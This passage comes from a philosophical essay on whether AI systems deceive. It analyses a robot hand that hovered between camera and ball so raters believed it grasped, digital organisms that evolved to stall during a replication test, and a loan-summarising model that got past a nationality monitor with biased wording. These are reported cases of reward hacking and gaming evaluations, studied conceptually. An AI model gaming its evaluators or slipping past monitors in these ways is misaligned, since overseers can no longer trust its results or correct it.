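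For the organisms, it is also unclear who had the false belief. The traditional definition allows chimpanzees, dogs and infants to be deceived if they can have beliefs, but an automatic rule that compares two replication rates is a poor candidate for having them. Ofria believed that his test kept replication from speeding up. The organisms made that belief false by evolving to stall in the test, much as a tenant who moves out makes it false that the flat is occupied, but this is different from giving him a false belief. Definitions that include *keeping* someone in a false belief fit him better, because the test went on approving mutants that were faster. But these definitions still require intention, and Lehman and colleagues state that evolution lacks the foresight and intentionality of human creativity.

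In IEEE Spectrum's *AI Deception*, Heather Roff, a researcher on AI and security, takes intent to require a theory of mind, the ability to reason about what others want and believe. If deception needs intent, then either an AI system has a theory of mind or the intent belongs to a person who uses the system as a tool. Neither option fits the hand or the organisms, since nobody at OpenAI wanted the raters fooled and Ofria wanted his test to work. Roff's remaining option is that a system can deceive unintentionally.

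Peter Park and colleagues avoid the choice in their survey, *AI Deception* (2023), by considering whether people would treat the same behaviour as deceptive in a human. A warehouse worker who held an empty hand in front of a box so that her supervisor's camera showed her lifting it would seem deceptive, but that is because we assume she knows about the camera and what her supervisor will think. We would then be judging the robot by an intention we had assumed in the worker. The comparison may be good enough for deciding which systems to worry about, which is Park and colleagues' purpose, but it does not show that the robot deceived anyone.

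### Testing for intention without reading minds

*Defining Deception in Structural Causal Games* (Ward, Toni and Belardinelli, 2023) keeps the requirement of intention but defines it by behaviour. A structural causal game is a diagram of chance events and of agents' decisions and payoffs. Arrows show what affects what, and what each agent can observe before deciding. Because the arrows represent causes, one can change part of the game and work out how the agents would then have acted.

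In the main example, an army is strong with probability 0.9 and weak otherwise, and only the army knows which. It either defends or retreats. An opponent sees this move and decides whether to attack, which benefits the opponent only if the army is weak. The army gets 2 points if it is not attacked, and 1 point for defending if it is strong or retreating if it is weak. In one equilibrium, the army always defends and the opponent attacks only if the army retreats.

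| Weak army's move | Points if the opponent attacks only after a retreat | Points if the opponent never attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Defend | 2 | 2 |
| Retreat | 1 | 3 |

Under Ward and colleagues' test of intention, an agent intends an effect if it would have decided differently had the effect already been achieved. For example, a weak army defends because this keeps the opponent from attacking. If the opponent were never going to attack, the army would do better to retreat.

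By their test, an agent believes a statement if it acts as though it knew the statement was true and would have acted differently had it known the statement was false. The opponent leaves the army alone, as it would if it knew the army was strong, but it would attack if it knew the army was weak. So when the army is weak, the opponent falsely believes it is strong.

On this account, one agent deceives another about a statement if it meets three conditions:

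1. It intends to bring about the other's decision.
2. The other believes the statement, and the statement is false.
3. It does not believe the statement itself.

If a submarine crew sends an honest message about a minefield and it gets garbled in transit, the senders do not deceive the crew that receives it, because they did not intend that crew to believe anything false. A tennis umpire who sees 99% of balls correctly but miscalls one does not deceive the player, because the umpire believes the call.

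Under these definitions, an automatic rule can much more easily count as deceived. Ofria's test kept a stalling mutant, as it would have kept one that was no faster than its parent in any environment. It would have removed the stalling mutant if it had been given the mutant's true rate. By the standard of Ward and colleagues, the test had a false belief, whether or not it had anything we would call a mind.

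The requirement about the deceiver's own belief is also easy to meet, so whether the hand's behaviour counts as deception still depends on intention. If the hand hovers in the same way whether or not it is holding the ball, its behaviour does not depend on which is true, and so it does not believe that it is holding the ball. Ward and colleagues apply the same reasoning to the army, which defends whether it is strong or weak. The comparison is imperfect, because the army's strength is a matter of chance, while the hand's grip depends on its own movements.

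### The aim of the training and the aim of the policy

For the robot hand, the test is whether hovering would still be worth doing if the rater would believe the grasp was real no matter what the hand did.

The answer is fairly clear for the training process, whose goal Christiano and colleagues define through people's preferences between clips. In the earlier invented example, the rater valued a hover at 0.8 and a visible failure at 0. If she were bound to see a grasp in every clip, both would be worth 1. Hovering would then tie with every alternative, whereas the weak army strictly prefers to retreat once it is safe. But a penalty of 0.01 for moving would break the tie, and training would favour a hand that never left its starting position. Training therefore favoured hovering for its effect on the rater. If we ascribe the aim of the training to the hand, the hand intended to influence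 her choice and meets all three conditions for deception.

Suppose now that training has ended and every rater is again certain to see a grasp. The policy's input has not changed, so the hand still moves in front of the ball. The policy therefore appears to fail the test, because it would produce the same movement even if the effect had already been achieved.

That result is a little unfair, because the comparison works only if the agent knows that the effect is already secured. A poker player who doesn't know that her opponent has decided to fold will still go ahead with a bluff, and she intends to deceive. Ward and colleagues can assume this knowledge because the agents in their games choose policies that suit the game they are in. A poker player can learn that her opponent is going to fold, but OpenAI described no input through which the hand's policy could receive information about its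 raters. If there was none, nobody could set up the comparison, and it would be more accurate to say that the policy had no intention about raters than that it had an innocent intention.

The same distinction applies to the organisms. An early, crude stalling response might stop a program from replicating on half of all ordinary inputs. If the test kept every mutant, selection would remove that response, so it could spread only because of its effect on the test. But a single organism has a fixed genome, so it stalls whenever it receives the test's number, even if the rule already guarantees that it will be kept.

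Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, look for deception in the trained system's decisions. They discuss image generators that, like CycleGAN's networks, learn by competing against a discriminator. In a sense, a generator learns to "trick" the discriminator, but they attribute this to adaptation during training rather than to any decision the generator makes when it runs.

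Smith and colleagues find a harder case in a language model that another research group trained to summarise loan applications. A second copy of the model read each summary and decided on the loan. The training data were deliberately biased, so the model earned more reward by favouring applicants of certain nationalities, but a monitor penalised any summary that mentioned nationality. The model learned to describe the disfavoured applicants in more critical language, which got past the monitor. It might have planned this each time to hide something, or it might have acquired a habit of writing harshly about some nationalities. Smith and colleagues guess it was a habit, because the training task was so narrow, but they say it would take further investigation to tell. The robot hand's training was probably narrower still, with a single task and raters who all saw the same view.

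*Tall Tales at Different Scales* makes the opposite assumption. This Alignment Forum post is about language models that learned to lie when their evaluator made systematic mistakes. It argues that the lies were intentional because the models were trained to be evaluated as truthful, though it describes this argument as informal.

The robot hand illustrates a gap in the argument. Its policy might move the gripper to a certain place relative to the ball, or it might predict what a rater will conclude from each position and choose the most convincing one. With a fixed camera, both policies could put the gripper in the same place and earn the same reward. The reward explains why either policy would survive training, but not which one training produced. Finding that out would take experiments designed to probe for internal aims.

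### Belief-like states in simple machines

Deception may not require beliefs and intentions of the human kind. Thormann's 2026 draft, *Defining Strategic AI Deception Through Generalized Propositional Attitudes*, replaces them with simpler states called g-beliefs and g-desires. Together, these states must function to cause behaviour that tends to bring about what the system g-desires if its g-belief is true. They must also be able to recombine, so that changing either one while keeping the other can change the behaviour.

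A thermostat passes Thormann's test because its information and its aim can vary independently. When set to 21 degrees, it turns the heating on if it measures 18 and off if it measures 23. It also turns the heating off if it still measures 18 but someone lowers the setting to 16. A table fails because it cannot remove a leg when people should stop sitting at it, even though its four legs function to let people sit there. Thormann also excludes an animal's warning call that always triggers flight, because the information that a predator is near cannot vary independently of the aim of making others flee.

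A fixed link from the test's numbers to stalling fails for the same reason as the warning call. An organism would need a second state, like the thermostat's dial, that could change whether the same number led to stalling or copying. Nobody has reported such a state in Ofria's organisms. Thormann suspects that many animals have g-beliefs and g-desires, but holds that a death-feigning response that always occurs when a predator seems near is no evidence of them.

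These states are arguably easier to attribute to Ofria's automatic test than to the organisms. The test compares a mutant's replication rate with its parent's, much as a thermostat compares a reading with a setting, and a change in either rate can change whether the mutant stays in the population.

A hand that always moved to one fixed position would be no more flexible than the table. If it moved to stay in front of a moving ball, its behaviour would vary with something like a g-belief about where the ball was. But it would also need a g-desire that could change, and a policy trained on one task may have no way to take on a second aim. A robot that follows written instructions is more likely to have such a g-desire, because the instruction can work like the thermostat's dial. If it were told to open the upper drawer instead of the middle one, it might reach for a different handle in the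 same scene.

Deception requires much more than passing this test. For what Thormann calls strategic deception, a system must cause another party to have a false belief that the system itself g-believes to be false. It must do so because it g-desires the other party to have that belief and g-believes that its behaviour will have this effect. The system therefore needs states that track what the other party believes, and no thermostat has such states.

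A system can deceive strategically without representing much of the world. Thormann imagines a game-playing AI whose training has given it states that track whether a certain move will make an opponent believe something false. If the AI used those states to choose the move whenever the false belief would help it win, it would deceive strategically, even if only within that game. The robot hand might operate in an equally narrow setting, but there is no sign that its movements depended on what a rater would conclude.

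### Deception as a matter of degree

*A Two-Step, Multidimensional Account of Deception in Language Models* (Dung, 2025) is more permissive. It sets a minimal requirement and then grades the systems that meet it. The requirement is that a system be able to produce false beliefs in others to achieve its own goals. According to Thormann, Dung counts a system as having a goal if ascribing one helps to explain or predict its behaviour, and the goal need not be an internal state that controls what the system does.

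In the thin sense, the hand can be said to have the goal of earning approval. This goal explains very well how the hovering arose, but it is less useful for predicting what the finished policy does, since the goal of staying between the camera and the ball predicts the same movements without mentioning a rater. The rater's false beliefs served the hand's goal if that goal was approval, but not if it was just to reach a position, so the difference between the aim of the training and the aim of the policy matters here too. For the organisms, replication is a natural goal to ascribe, and passing the test did help their lines replicate, but whether they produced false *beliefs* depends on whether the automatic test can be said to have beliefs.

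Dung characterises systems that meet the minimal requirement on five dimensions: skillfulness, learning, deceptive inclination, explicitness and situational awareness. Thormann explains skillfulness as the likelihood of success, explicitness as having explicit internal representations, and situational awareness as how much information the system has about its circumstances. If both cases meet the requirement, and "learning" and "deceptive inclination" have their ordinary senses, the two cases would compare roughly as follows.

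| Dimension | Robot hand | Digital organisms |
|---|---|---|
| Skillfulness | Fooled raters from one view; depth lines made this harder | Passed the fixed-number test by stalling |
| Learning | Training changed the policy | Selection changed the population; no sign that individuals learned |
| Deceptive inclination | Hovered in an unreported share of attempts | Stalled when given the test's numbers |
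| Explicitness | Unknown | Unknown |
| Situational awareness | Unknown whether it responded to the camera | Responded to one feature of the test |

The organisms showed more situational awareness than the hand, although they are much simpler than most trained policies. Their inputs differed inside and outside the test, so selection could favor behaving differently in each. With one fixed camera, the hand never faced a situation in which hovering would fail, so it could not learn when to hover.

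Grading lets people agree on most of the table even if they disagree about what "deception" means. But the unknown entries for explicitness matter most to someone who thinks deception requires intention.

### Opossums and honest mistakes

An opossum that plays dead and a stick insect that looks like a twig are standard examples of animal deception, but both can fool a predator without intending to. A definition that requires intention excludes them, and so seems to leave out the cases biologists had in mind. Such a definition could still include some animals. Smith and colleagues, adapting a scale that Mitchell and Thompson published in 1986, distinguish passive deception like the stick insect's, conditioned deception like the opossum's, and complex deception, in which an animal acts because of the effect on another's mind. They mention primates and corvids as animals that researchers have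 observed deceiving others in sophisticated ways.

Thormann defends the exclusion with a case about error. It is Monday, but Mary's phone shows the wrong date and she believes it is Tuesday. John mocks her for this, which she hates, so she shows him the phone, and he comes to believe it is Tuesday too. Mary has caused a false belief, and she acted because that belief would serve her goal of not being mocked. She only made a mistake, but she would count as having deceived John if Dung's minimal requirement were a full definition of deception. Dung does not offer it as a full definition, and agrees that in systems with beliefs, those beliefs matter more than whether a falsehood served a goal.

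A language model could make the same kind of mistake. Thormann's example assumes that there is no seahorse emoji, but that a model has learned from internet forums that there is one. When a user asks about the emoji, the model answers that it exists and links to a forum post. This convinces the user, and convincing users may help the model earn good feedback. But the answer is correct according to what the model has learned.

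These examples show that a definition of deception needs more than a false belief and a benefit, but not that it needs an intention. Mary is innocent because she believes what her phone shows, whereas on the published evidence the hand did not believe it was holding the ball. The hover also differs from Steffi's remark about Lewis. Steffi would have said the same thing if Paul had understood her, but training kept the hover because the raters mistook it for a grasp. An account based on the function for which selection kept a behaviour might therefore separate Mary from the hand without attributing a mind to the hand, and could also count the opossum as a deceiver.

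### Dishonesty and blame

When we call a person dishonest, we mean more than that someone else ended up with a false belief. Steffi, for example, misled Paul twice without being dishonest. Calling the hand dishonest would imply that something in its policy represented the failed grasp, or what the raters would believe, and that this representation helped produce the movement. We would need evidence of this to say that the hand tried to fool its raters, but not to say that it misled them.

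The difference matters in practice because the two kinds of deception may need different remedies. Smith and colleagues concentrate on complex deception because they expect ordinary methods to deal with much of the rest. For example, developers can measure how much chatbots flatter their users and change the training to reduce it. But a system that deceives strategically and knows its situation might undermine the measurement. OpenAI used an ordinary method to fix the robot hand, giving the raters a better view and relying on training to correct the behavior.

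However, a false appearance can survive an attempt to remove it without any intention to deceive. After Ofria randomised the test's inputs, his population got past the new test as well, by performing useful tasks only some of the time. A person who changed tactics like this would presumably be planning to evade the test, but in Avida new mutations and further selection were enough, and no organism needed to know that the test had changed.

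If neither system had an intention, responsibility for the false appearances lies mainly with the people who set up the evaluations. Lehman and colleagues write that evolution often reveals that researchers asked for something far different from what they thought they were asking for, and compare this to a genie that grants a wish too literally. OpenAI acknowledged that its method works only as well as the evaluator's intuition about what looks correct. It would make little sense to blame a contractor who had a few seconds to judge a clip filmed from one angle that someone else had chosen.

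Ofria was responsible for the test, but that does not make him at fault for its failure. He had good reasons to use fixed inputs, and he could hardly have looked up how the same approach had worked for others. An experimenter who built the same test now would have less of an excuse, because several accounts of the episode have been published.

People can also decide on precautions without settling what a system intended. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (Starace, Baumgaertner and Soule, 2026) proposes four levels of safeguards for research on deceptive algorithms, modelled on laboratory biosafety levels. The level depends on the harm the research could enable, whatever the researchers intended. By the same reasoning, a system that could do serious harm by misleading people would presumably need strong safeguards whether or not it intended to mislead them, and a simulated hand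 that fools a few raters would need few in either case.

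## Whether a misleading function is enough

Female fireflies of the genus *Photuris* can imitate the mating flashes of females of another genus, *Photinus*. When a *Photinus* male flies down, the *Photuris* female eats him. The philosophers Artiga and Paternotte (2017) write in *Deception* that she is clearly deceiving him, although she surely lacks complex mental states such as intentions and beliefs. Biologists have definitions of deception that cover her. If a firefly can deceive without intending to, a robot hand or a 50-instruction program may be able to as well.

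Some animals mislead by playing dead. The Western hog-nosed snake first behaves like a venomous snake, and if that doesn't deter a predator, it plays dead and gives off a smell of decay. The Livingston cichlid, a fish from Lake Malawi, plays dead to attract small scavengers, then attacks them when they come close. Ofria's organisms were more like the snake, since his test left an apparently sterile mutant alone.

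### A misleading signal that pays

Birch (2019), in *Altruistic Deception*, sets out a definition that the biologists Searcy and Nowicki published in 2005. On their view, deception occurs when a receiver registers something from a signaller and responds in a way that benefits the signaller and would be appropriate if the signal meant X, but X is false. The male firefly registers the flashes and flies down, which would be appropriate if they meant that a *Photinus* female was waiting.

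Under a functional definition, a benefit to the signaller, rather than an intention to mislead, distinguishes deception from error. Tufted capuchin monkeys sometimes give alarm calls when no predator is near, which distracts dominant monkeys and leaves more food for the caller. A capuchin may also give the call because it has mistaken something harmless for a predator. Both calls mislead other monkeys, but only the first kind regularly benefits the caller.

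The robot hand fits most of this definition. A rater sees a clip and picks it, which would be appropriate if the clip showed a grasp. The benefit to the hand is less clear, because a simulated hand doesn't need food or mates. The nearest equivalent is reinforcement, since each mistaken choice makes hovering more likely. Ofria's organisms benefited more literally, because passing the test allowed them to leave descendants.

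Birch thinks the word "appropriate" makes Searcy and Nowicki's definition of deception too broad. Fleeing from an alarm call would be appropriate if the call meant that a vehicle full of poachers was coming. Under the definition, any alarm call that benefits the caller is therefore deceptive whenever there are no poachers nearby. He argues that the signal's actual meaning is what matters, and that Searcy and Nowicki do not explain how to establish it.

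### Bits towards a falsehood

The philosopher Brian Skyrms avoided meanings by using probabilities. In his 2010 account, the information that a signal $m$ carries about a state of the world $q$ is

$$I(m,q) = \log_2 \frac{P(q \mid m)}{P(q)}$$

where $P(q)$ is the probability of the state before the signal and $P(q \mid m)$ is its probability afterwards. A signal that doubles the probability carries 1 bit, and one that leaves it unchanged carries none. Skyrms counts a signal as misinformation if it raises the probability of something false or lowers the probability of what is true. It is deceptive if, in addition, senders use it systematically and benefit at the receiver's expense.

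Suppose a rater gives "grasped" a probability of 0.2 before she sees a clip and 0.9 afterwards, but the hand was only hovering. The clip carried log₂(0.9/0.2), or about 2.17 bits, of information in favour of the false claim "grasped". The probability of the true claim, "not grasped", fell from 0.8 to 0.1, a change of log₂(0.1/0.8), or −3 bits.

Birch points out that Skyrms's probabilities are objective probabilities, given what the receiver has received, rather than degrees of belief, so the measure also works for receivers that believe nothing. The invented figures are objective in this sense only if they match how often the hand really grasps. They would match if 900 attempts consisted of 180 grasps, 20 hovers and 700 visible failures.

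| What happened | Share of all attempts | Share of clips that look like a grasp |
|---|---|---|
| Real grasp | 20% | 90% |
| Hover | 2.2% | 10% |
| Visible failure | 77.8% | 0% |

Fallis and Lewis, in *Toward a Formal Analysis of Deceptive Signaling*, agree with Skyrms that a deceptive signal is a misleading one that benefits its sender. But they think some signals that count as misleading under his formula are not. Suppose a ball is hidden under one of three cups. You lift the third cup and find nothing, so the probability for each of the others rises from 1/3 to 1/2. One of those cups is also empty, so by Skyrms's measure you have received 0.58 bits of misleading information, even though you have only ruled out a wrong answer. Fallis and Lewis would call a signal misleading only if it makes the receiver's probabilities less accurate overall.

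The table has the same structure as the cups. A clip that looks like a grasp rules out a visible failure and multiplies the probabilities of a grasp and a hover by the same factor, 4.5. By Fallis and Lewis's reasoning, a hover would not mislead a rater who knew these frequencies, because she would have ruled out one false possibility and learned nothing wrong about the other two. That is hard to accept if she only wanted to know whether the hand was holding the object, since her probability for the wrong answer, that it was, rose from 0.2 to 0.9.

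Measures of accuracy disagree about whether the rater ended up better informed. Under the logarithmic rule she did, because the rule depends only on the probability of what actually happened, here a hover, and that rose from 0.022 to 0.1. The Brier rule adds up the squared errors over all three possibilities, and that total rose slightly, from 1.60 to 1.62, which means she was worse informed. Birch objects to the accuracy approach partly because the rules can disagree like this, and partly because he doubts that biologists could apply them in the field.

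Fallis and Lewis conclude that the *Photuris* female firefly is sneaky but not deceptive. Once predators and prey have settled into a stable pattern, the flash only rules out the possibility that neither kind of female is nearby. It does not change the relative odds of the two kinds. Birch counts this conclusion against their view, since biologists treat such mimicry as a core example of deception.

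They do accept that the flash was misleading when the mimicry began, because at that time it made a mate much more probable than a predator. OpenAI's raters were probably in the position of those early males. If they had never considered that the hand might be hovering, a convincing clip would have made them nearly certain that it had grasped the object. But if training continued until every convincing clip showed a hover, a rater who knew this would no longer be misled. On this approach, the hand misled its raters because its policy changed before their expectations did.

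Fallis and Lewis also object to how Skyrms measures benefit. He compares what the sender earns with what it would have earned if the receiver had known the truth. In one of their examples, a sender in a certain state earns 4 from a misleading signal, 0 from a signal that reveals the truth and 12 from an uninformative one. By Skyrms's measure, the misleading signal benefits the sender, because 4 is more than 0. But the sender's average, weighted by how often it uses each signal, is 4.5, so the misleading signal becomes rarer under the replicator equation. Its use could be an accident that selection is removing. In the invented example from the start of training, hovering passes the stricter test of beating the average, scoring 0.8 against 0.26.

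### Deception as a function

Artiga and Paternotte drop costs and benefits from the definition of deception. They call a state deceptive if it has the function of causing misinformation and does cause it. By "function" they mean the effect that explains why the thing exists. A heart pumps blood and makes a thumping noise, but only the pumping explains why animals have hearts. A screwdriver exists because of what its designer intended it to do. The account therefore covers both a person's lie, whose function comes from an intention, and the firefly's flash, whose function comes from selection.

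Requiring a misleading function separates deception from error without referring to benefit. A capuchin that gives an alarm call by mistake misinforms others, but that is not the call's function, because alarm calls exist as a result of having often enough been about real predators.

The deceptive state need not be a signal. Some passion flowers have structures that resemble butterfly eggs close to hatching, which *Heliconius* butterflies avoid. On a common definition, a signal works because the receiver's response to it has also evolved. The butterfly's response evolved for real eggs, so the plant's structures are not signals in this sense. Similarly, the people who judged OpenAI's robot had learned to recognise a grasp from hands that were really holding things.

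Deception also doesn't require the deceiver to gain or the target to lose. A person may tell a white lie to spare someone's feelings even if it harms her somewhat. After a chimpanzee called Yeroen hurt his hand in a fight with a male called Nikkie, Yeroen limped only when Nikkie was around. If the limp kept Nikkie from attacking, it deceived him, whether or not attacking would have benefited Nikkie.

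Artiga and Paternotte found no real animal that deceives another for the other's benefit, so they used imaginary examples. Birch suggests the southern pied babbler, a bird of the Kalahari, as a real one. Adults give a purring call when they feed their young, who learn to associate it with food. Adults also purr after an alarm call, even when they have no food, and the fledglings move towards them and away from the predator.

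These cases help in assessing the robot hand, because it is unclear what would count as a benefit to the hand or a loss to its raters. On Artiga and Paternotte's account, whether the hovering was deceptive depends only on why it persisted.

The account also makes deception depend on history. Artiga and Paternotte imagine a sudden mutation that makes part of a population misuse an existing signal. They compare this to a collective error, because the misleading effect has not yet helped the mutation spread. By the same reasoning, the first hover in training only misled the rater. A later hover that looked the same could be deceptive, because the rater's earlier mistakes had helped produce it.

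A deceptive trait may be unstable, since targets keep getting better at detecting it. Artiga and Paternotte argue that it can still acquire a function, because a function only has to explain why a trait has persisted recently. The robot hand's hovering may not have lasted long, but it only had to last long enough for the raters' choices to reinforce it.

### Copying a grasp

Birch objects to this account's definition of misinformation. Suppose a monkey has one alarm call for both hawks and snakes because it can't produce two. When it calls after seeing a snake, this also raises the probability of a hawk, which is misinformation by Skyrms's measure. If selection kept the call because of the state it causes in listeners, the monkey counts as deceiving them, although it is informing them as well as it can.

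Under Birch's own definition, a deceptive signal must elicit a response that exists because it is useful in some *other* situation, and must make that situation seem more probable. The sender must also use the signal as part of a strategy that selection has maintained at least partly because of the response. Looking around after the monkey's call is useful whether there is a hawk or a snake, so the call isn't deceptive. Flying down to a flash, by contrast, is useful only if the female is a mate. A rater's preference for clips of this kind likewise makes sense only because some hands really grasp, and that preference helped to maintain the hovering.

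*Deception as Mimicry* (Artiga and Paternotte 2023) responds to Birch and others by replacing "misinformation" with false representation, meaning a state in the receiver that is about something but is inaccurate. On the revised account, a deceptive trait has the function of causing such a state by being a partial copy of something else, called the model. Monarch and viceroy butterflies look alike and both taste unpleasant. A bird that avoids one without knowing which it has seen lacks some information but has no false representation. Artiga and Paternotte now distinguish hiding the truth in this way from deceiving.

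The robot hand fits the revised account well. The model is a hand grasping the object, and the hovering hand copies it only as seen from one camera. Artiga and Paternotte say that a copy has to be good enough only for the observer's perceptual abilities, and OpenAI's depth lines improved those abilities without changing the copy. The account applies even if the hand never managed a real grasp in training, because the model can be a type that nobody has encountered, as when a liar uses a sentence that no one has spoken before.

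The organisms that stalled mimicked mutants that really cannot replicate. Ofria tested many harmful mutations, so such mutants presumably came up often, and a stalling organism looked just like one in the test.

### What kept the hand hovering

The hand deceived the raters in this sense if hovering was reinforced *because* it misled them. The training method and OpenAI's account make this likely, but a rater may instead have known that neither clip showed a grasp and preferred the one in which the hand was closer to the object, as a teacher might give half marks for a good attempt. Her choice would then have rewarded apparent progress.

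Under that explanation, the rater was still mistaken if the hand was well in front of the object and only looked close. The explanation rules out deception only if the hand really was close and the rater knew it held nothing. OpenAI's remedy is evidence against that possibility, because adding lines to help people judge depth would not have corrected a rater who already judged it correctly. Without the raters' choices or reasons, it is impossible to say how much each explanation contributed.

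The hand misled the people, but it did not mislead the reward model. The model's high score for a hover correctly predicted the people's mistaken choice.

This matters for how long the function lasts. Suppose the raters had stopped work halfway through training while the policy continued to learn from the reward model alone. Hovering would still have earned reward, but its recent persistence would have depended on the raters' old mistakes, stored in the reward model. With nobody watching, it would be debatable whether hovering still had the function of misleading anyone. In the experiments that Christiano and colleagues describe, rating and training ran at the same time, so this problem does not arise if OpenAI trained the hand the same way.

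### Whether a test can be misinformed

The organisms raise a different problem, because selection kept their stalling for its effect on a piece of software. This is not a problem in Skyrms's framework, where even bacteria can send and receive signals. Fallis and Lewis add in a footnote that we might want to talk about deceiving simple machines.

Artiga and Paternotte's revised account is more demanding because it requires the receiver to have at least a minimal capacity to represent things, though not to have concepts. They leave open what representation consists of, but mention a simple theory in which a state represents a condition if some mechanism in the receiver has the function of producing that state when the condition holds.

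Ofria's test had a mechanism of roughly this kind, and it gave a result of 0 for a mutant that stalled. That result was true if its function was to represent how fast the mutant replicated in the test, but false if its function was to represent how fast the mutant would replicate in the population.

The same choice arises with a car's fuel gauge. On a steep slope, fuel collects at one end of the tank, and a float at that end measures a high level. The level is high there, but we say the gauge is wrong because its purpose is to show how much fuel is left. Similarly, Ofria built his test to keep replication from speeding up, so it is reasonable to say that the result was false and that the organisms misinformed the test.

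Someone who thinks only living things can represent anything can resist this conclusion. Artiga and Paternotte offer two answers to a similar question about bacteria. If bacteria have some minimal form of cognition, they can be deceived. If they don't, their interactions may still look like deception because they share its usual features, such as a gain for the sender and a loss for the receiver. The same two answers are available for the test, and neither changes the explanation of why the stalling spread.

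Ofria was misled too, but selection would have favoured stalling even if he had never looked at the results. Similarly, a hiker may take a hog-nosed snake for dead, but the snake's performance evolved because of its effect on predators. Artiga and Paternotte's original definition does not require the misled party to be the one whose responses shaped the trait, so it could count both the hiker and Ofria as deceived. It seems more informative to say that the organisms deceived the test, and that Ofria was wrong because he relied on it.

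A functional account can also cover the organisms that got past the test, despite its random inputs, by performing useful tasks only some of the time. When such an organism happened to skip its task during the test, it registered a lower replication rate than usual, and inconsistent performance spread because of these false results. The strategy failed whenever an organism performed the task during the test, but a trait can have a function that it often fails to carry out; many lures, for example, catch nothing most of the time.

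### Training history or the designer's purpose

Artiga and Paternotte trace the functions of tools to their designers and those of animal traits to selection. A trained robot has both designers and a history that resembles selection, and for the robot hand these lead to different conclusions about whether hovering had a misleading function. OpenAI wanted the hand to grasp, so by its designers' purpose hovering was a malfunction, which can mislead people without deceiving them, as a stopped clock does. But hovering persisted in training because it looked like grasping.

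*Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics*, an abstract for a 2026 conference, addresses the related question of what determines what an AI system's internal states represent. Many philosophers answer by looking at the states' history. On this view, activity in a frog's brain represents flies because it helped earlier frogs by carrying information about flies, and training can give an AI system's internal states their functions in the same way.

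The abstract argues instead for "deployment functions", which come from what people design, deploy or use a system to do. A chatbot that companies deploy to answer factual questions has that function, even if it was trained to predict the next word. A part of the system has a function if it contributes to that use, whether or not anyone knows how. Roman concrete, for example, lasts in seawater because some of its minerals form plate-like structures that resist fractures. The Romans knew nothing about these structures, but they wanted concrete that would survive in the sea, so the minerals had the function of helping it survive.

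The main argument for deployment functions is that researchers who study a system's internals usually want to predict its failures and make it more useful. For this, they need to know how its parts contribute to its present job, and what the parts did during training may be irrelevant.

The hover didn't serve OpenAI's purpose, which is a good reason to call it a failure but doesn't explain why the hand failed in this particular way. A broken motor that kept the hand from grasping would have served that purpose just as badly. Only the training history explains why the hand ended up in the one place where its failure looked like success. Functional deception concerns why a misleading behaviour persists, so the training history is more relevant here than OpenAI's purpose.

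Someone's purposes can still give a behavior a misleading function when training did not. A dishonest salesman might buy a robot that hovers because of a loose cable and film it from the front to convince customers that it grasps well. The hovering would then have the function of misleading them, because he uses it that way. Ofria's organisms could get such a function only from their evolutionary history, because he wanted to learn how they withstood mutations, which did not require them to stall.

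### The functional view in AI research

AI researchers adopted the biological definition to avoid arguments about machine minds. *Alignment of Language Agents* (2021), a paper on how AI systems that communicate in language can go wrong, closely follows Searcy and Nowicki's definition and calls this functional deception, as opposed to intentional deception. Under this definition, the human receiver must respond in a way that benefits the system. For a system trained on people's ratings, the obvious benefit is a better rating, which the robot hand also obtained.

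Peter Park and colleagues, whose definition Lang and colleagues adapted for deceptive inflation, require the "systematic inducement of false beliefs". Their main examples are language models and systems built to compete, such as CICERO, Meta's system for playing the board game Diplomacy. The word "systematic" excludes occasional slips, much as it does for Skyrms. Because the definition requires false beliefs, it fits the digital organisms less well than the robot hand.

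A 2025 survey, also titled *AI Deception*, bases its formal definition on signalling theory from animal studies. It claims that systems with enough capability and incentive "inevitably engage in deceptive behaviors" when external conditions trigger them. Ofria's organisms had the capability, the incentive and the trigger, since they could evolve to stall, they had to pass a test, and the test's fixed numbers gave them a cue. But "inevitably" is too strong, because some robots in the foraging experiment by Mitri and colleagues kept revealing where the food was, although they lost points by doing so.

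Definitions this broad also cover human behaviour that few people would call deceptive. Women in Renaissance Venice used belladonna extract to widen their pupils because wide pupils were thought beautiful. According to one explanation, wide pupils are attractive because they look like a sign of sexual arousal. If so, the practice persisted because it gave a false impression, and a functional account would count it as deception even though the women did not know why it worked. Such an account would also count subtle make-up that makes a television presenter look ten years younger, even if he only wants to look his best.

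Some philosophers accept this consequence. They reserve a separate word, such as "deceitful", for people who mean to mislead, so they would say that the women's behaviour was deceptive but the women were not deceitful. This reply works as long as writers distinguish the two words. A reader who learns that an AI system "deceived its evaluators" will probably assume that it meant to mislead them, but for the hand and the organisms there is evidence only of deceptive behaviour.

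Daniel Chávez Heras, a lecturer in digital culture at King's College London, made a different criticism of research into deception by AI systems that play Diplomacy, poker and StarCraft. Designers had built these systems to do well in settings where deceit helps, so in his view they were performing "as they are supposed to". He was more surprised that the designers had not foreseen deceit, or had not wanted to. He also thought the researchers treated AI systems as if they had beliefs and desires, while admitting that it was unclear whether anyone should.

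A defender of the functional view can agree that the systems did what their training rewarded, just as the firefly's flashes do what selection favoured. On this view, the behaviour is deceptive because it has a history of being rewarded for misleading others, so pointing to that history does not show that the label is wrong.

Chávez Heras's description also fits games better than it fits the hand. Poker allows bluffing, and a designer who wants a strong player has reason to want it to bluff. Nobody at OpenAI wanted a hand that hovered. The hand performed as it was supposed to only if "supposed to" refers to the reward it received and not to OpenAI's purpose in training it.

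He is more convincing when he says that whoever gives a system its goals is part of the system. He asks who is more deceptive, a program trained to excel at such games or a company that tries to persuade people it won't lie to win. A company that knowingly does this is deceptive in the traditional sense, because it has beliefs and intentions. OpenAI, by contrast, published an animation of the robot hand's false grasp and explained what was wrong with it.

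## What evidence would separate deception from accident

Whether a behaviour has a misleading function depends on its history, while whether a system intends to mislead depends on what happens inside it when it acts. Evidence about one can leave the other open. Four questions help to keep them apart, and each asks for more than the one before:

1. Did the behaviour mislead the evaluator?
2. Did it persist because it misled the evaluator?
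3. Does the running system act differently when only the evaluator's information changes?
4. Does the system represent what the evaluator believes?

The order of these questions isn't strictly logical, because a later one can be answered yes when earlier ones are answered no. A child telling her first lie may represent what her father believes, even though nobody has ever rewarded her for lying and the lie may not fool him. The hand and the organisms started out with no ability to represent beliefs, so for them the later questions need stronger evidence.

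| | Robot hand | Digital organisms |
|---|---|---|
| Misled the evaluator | Observed, though OpenAI gives no counts | Observed: the test passed mutants that were faster in the population |
| Persisted because it misled | Inferred from the training method and OpenAI's remedy | Inferred from the test's rule and the effect of changing its inputs |
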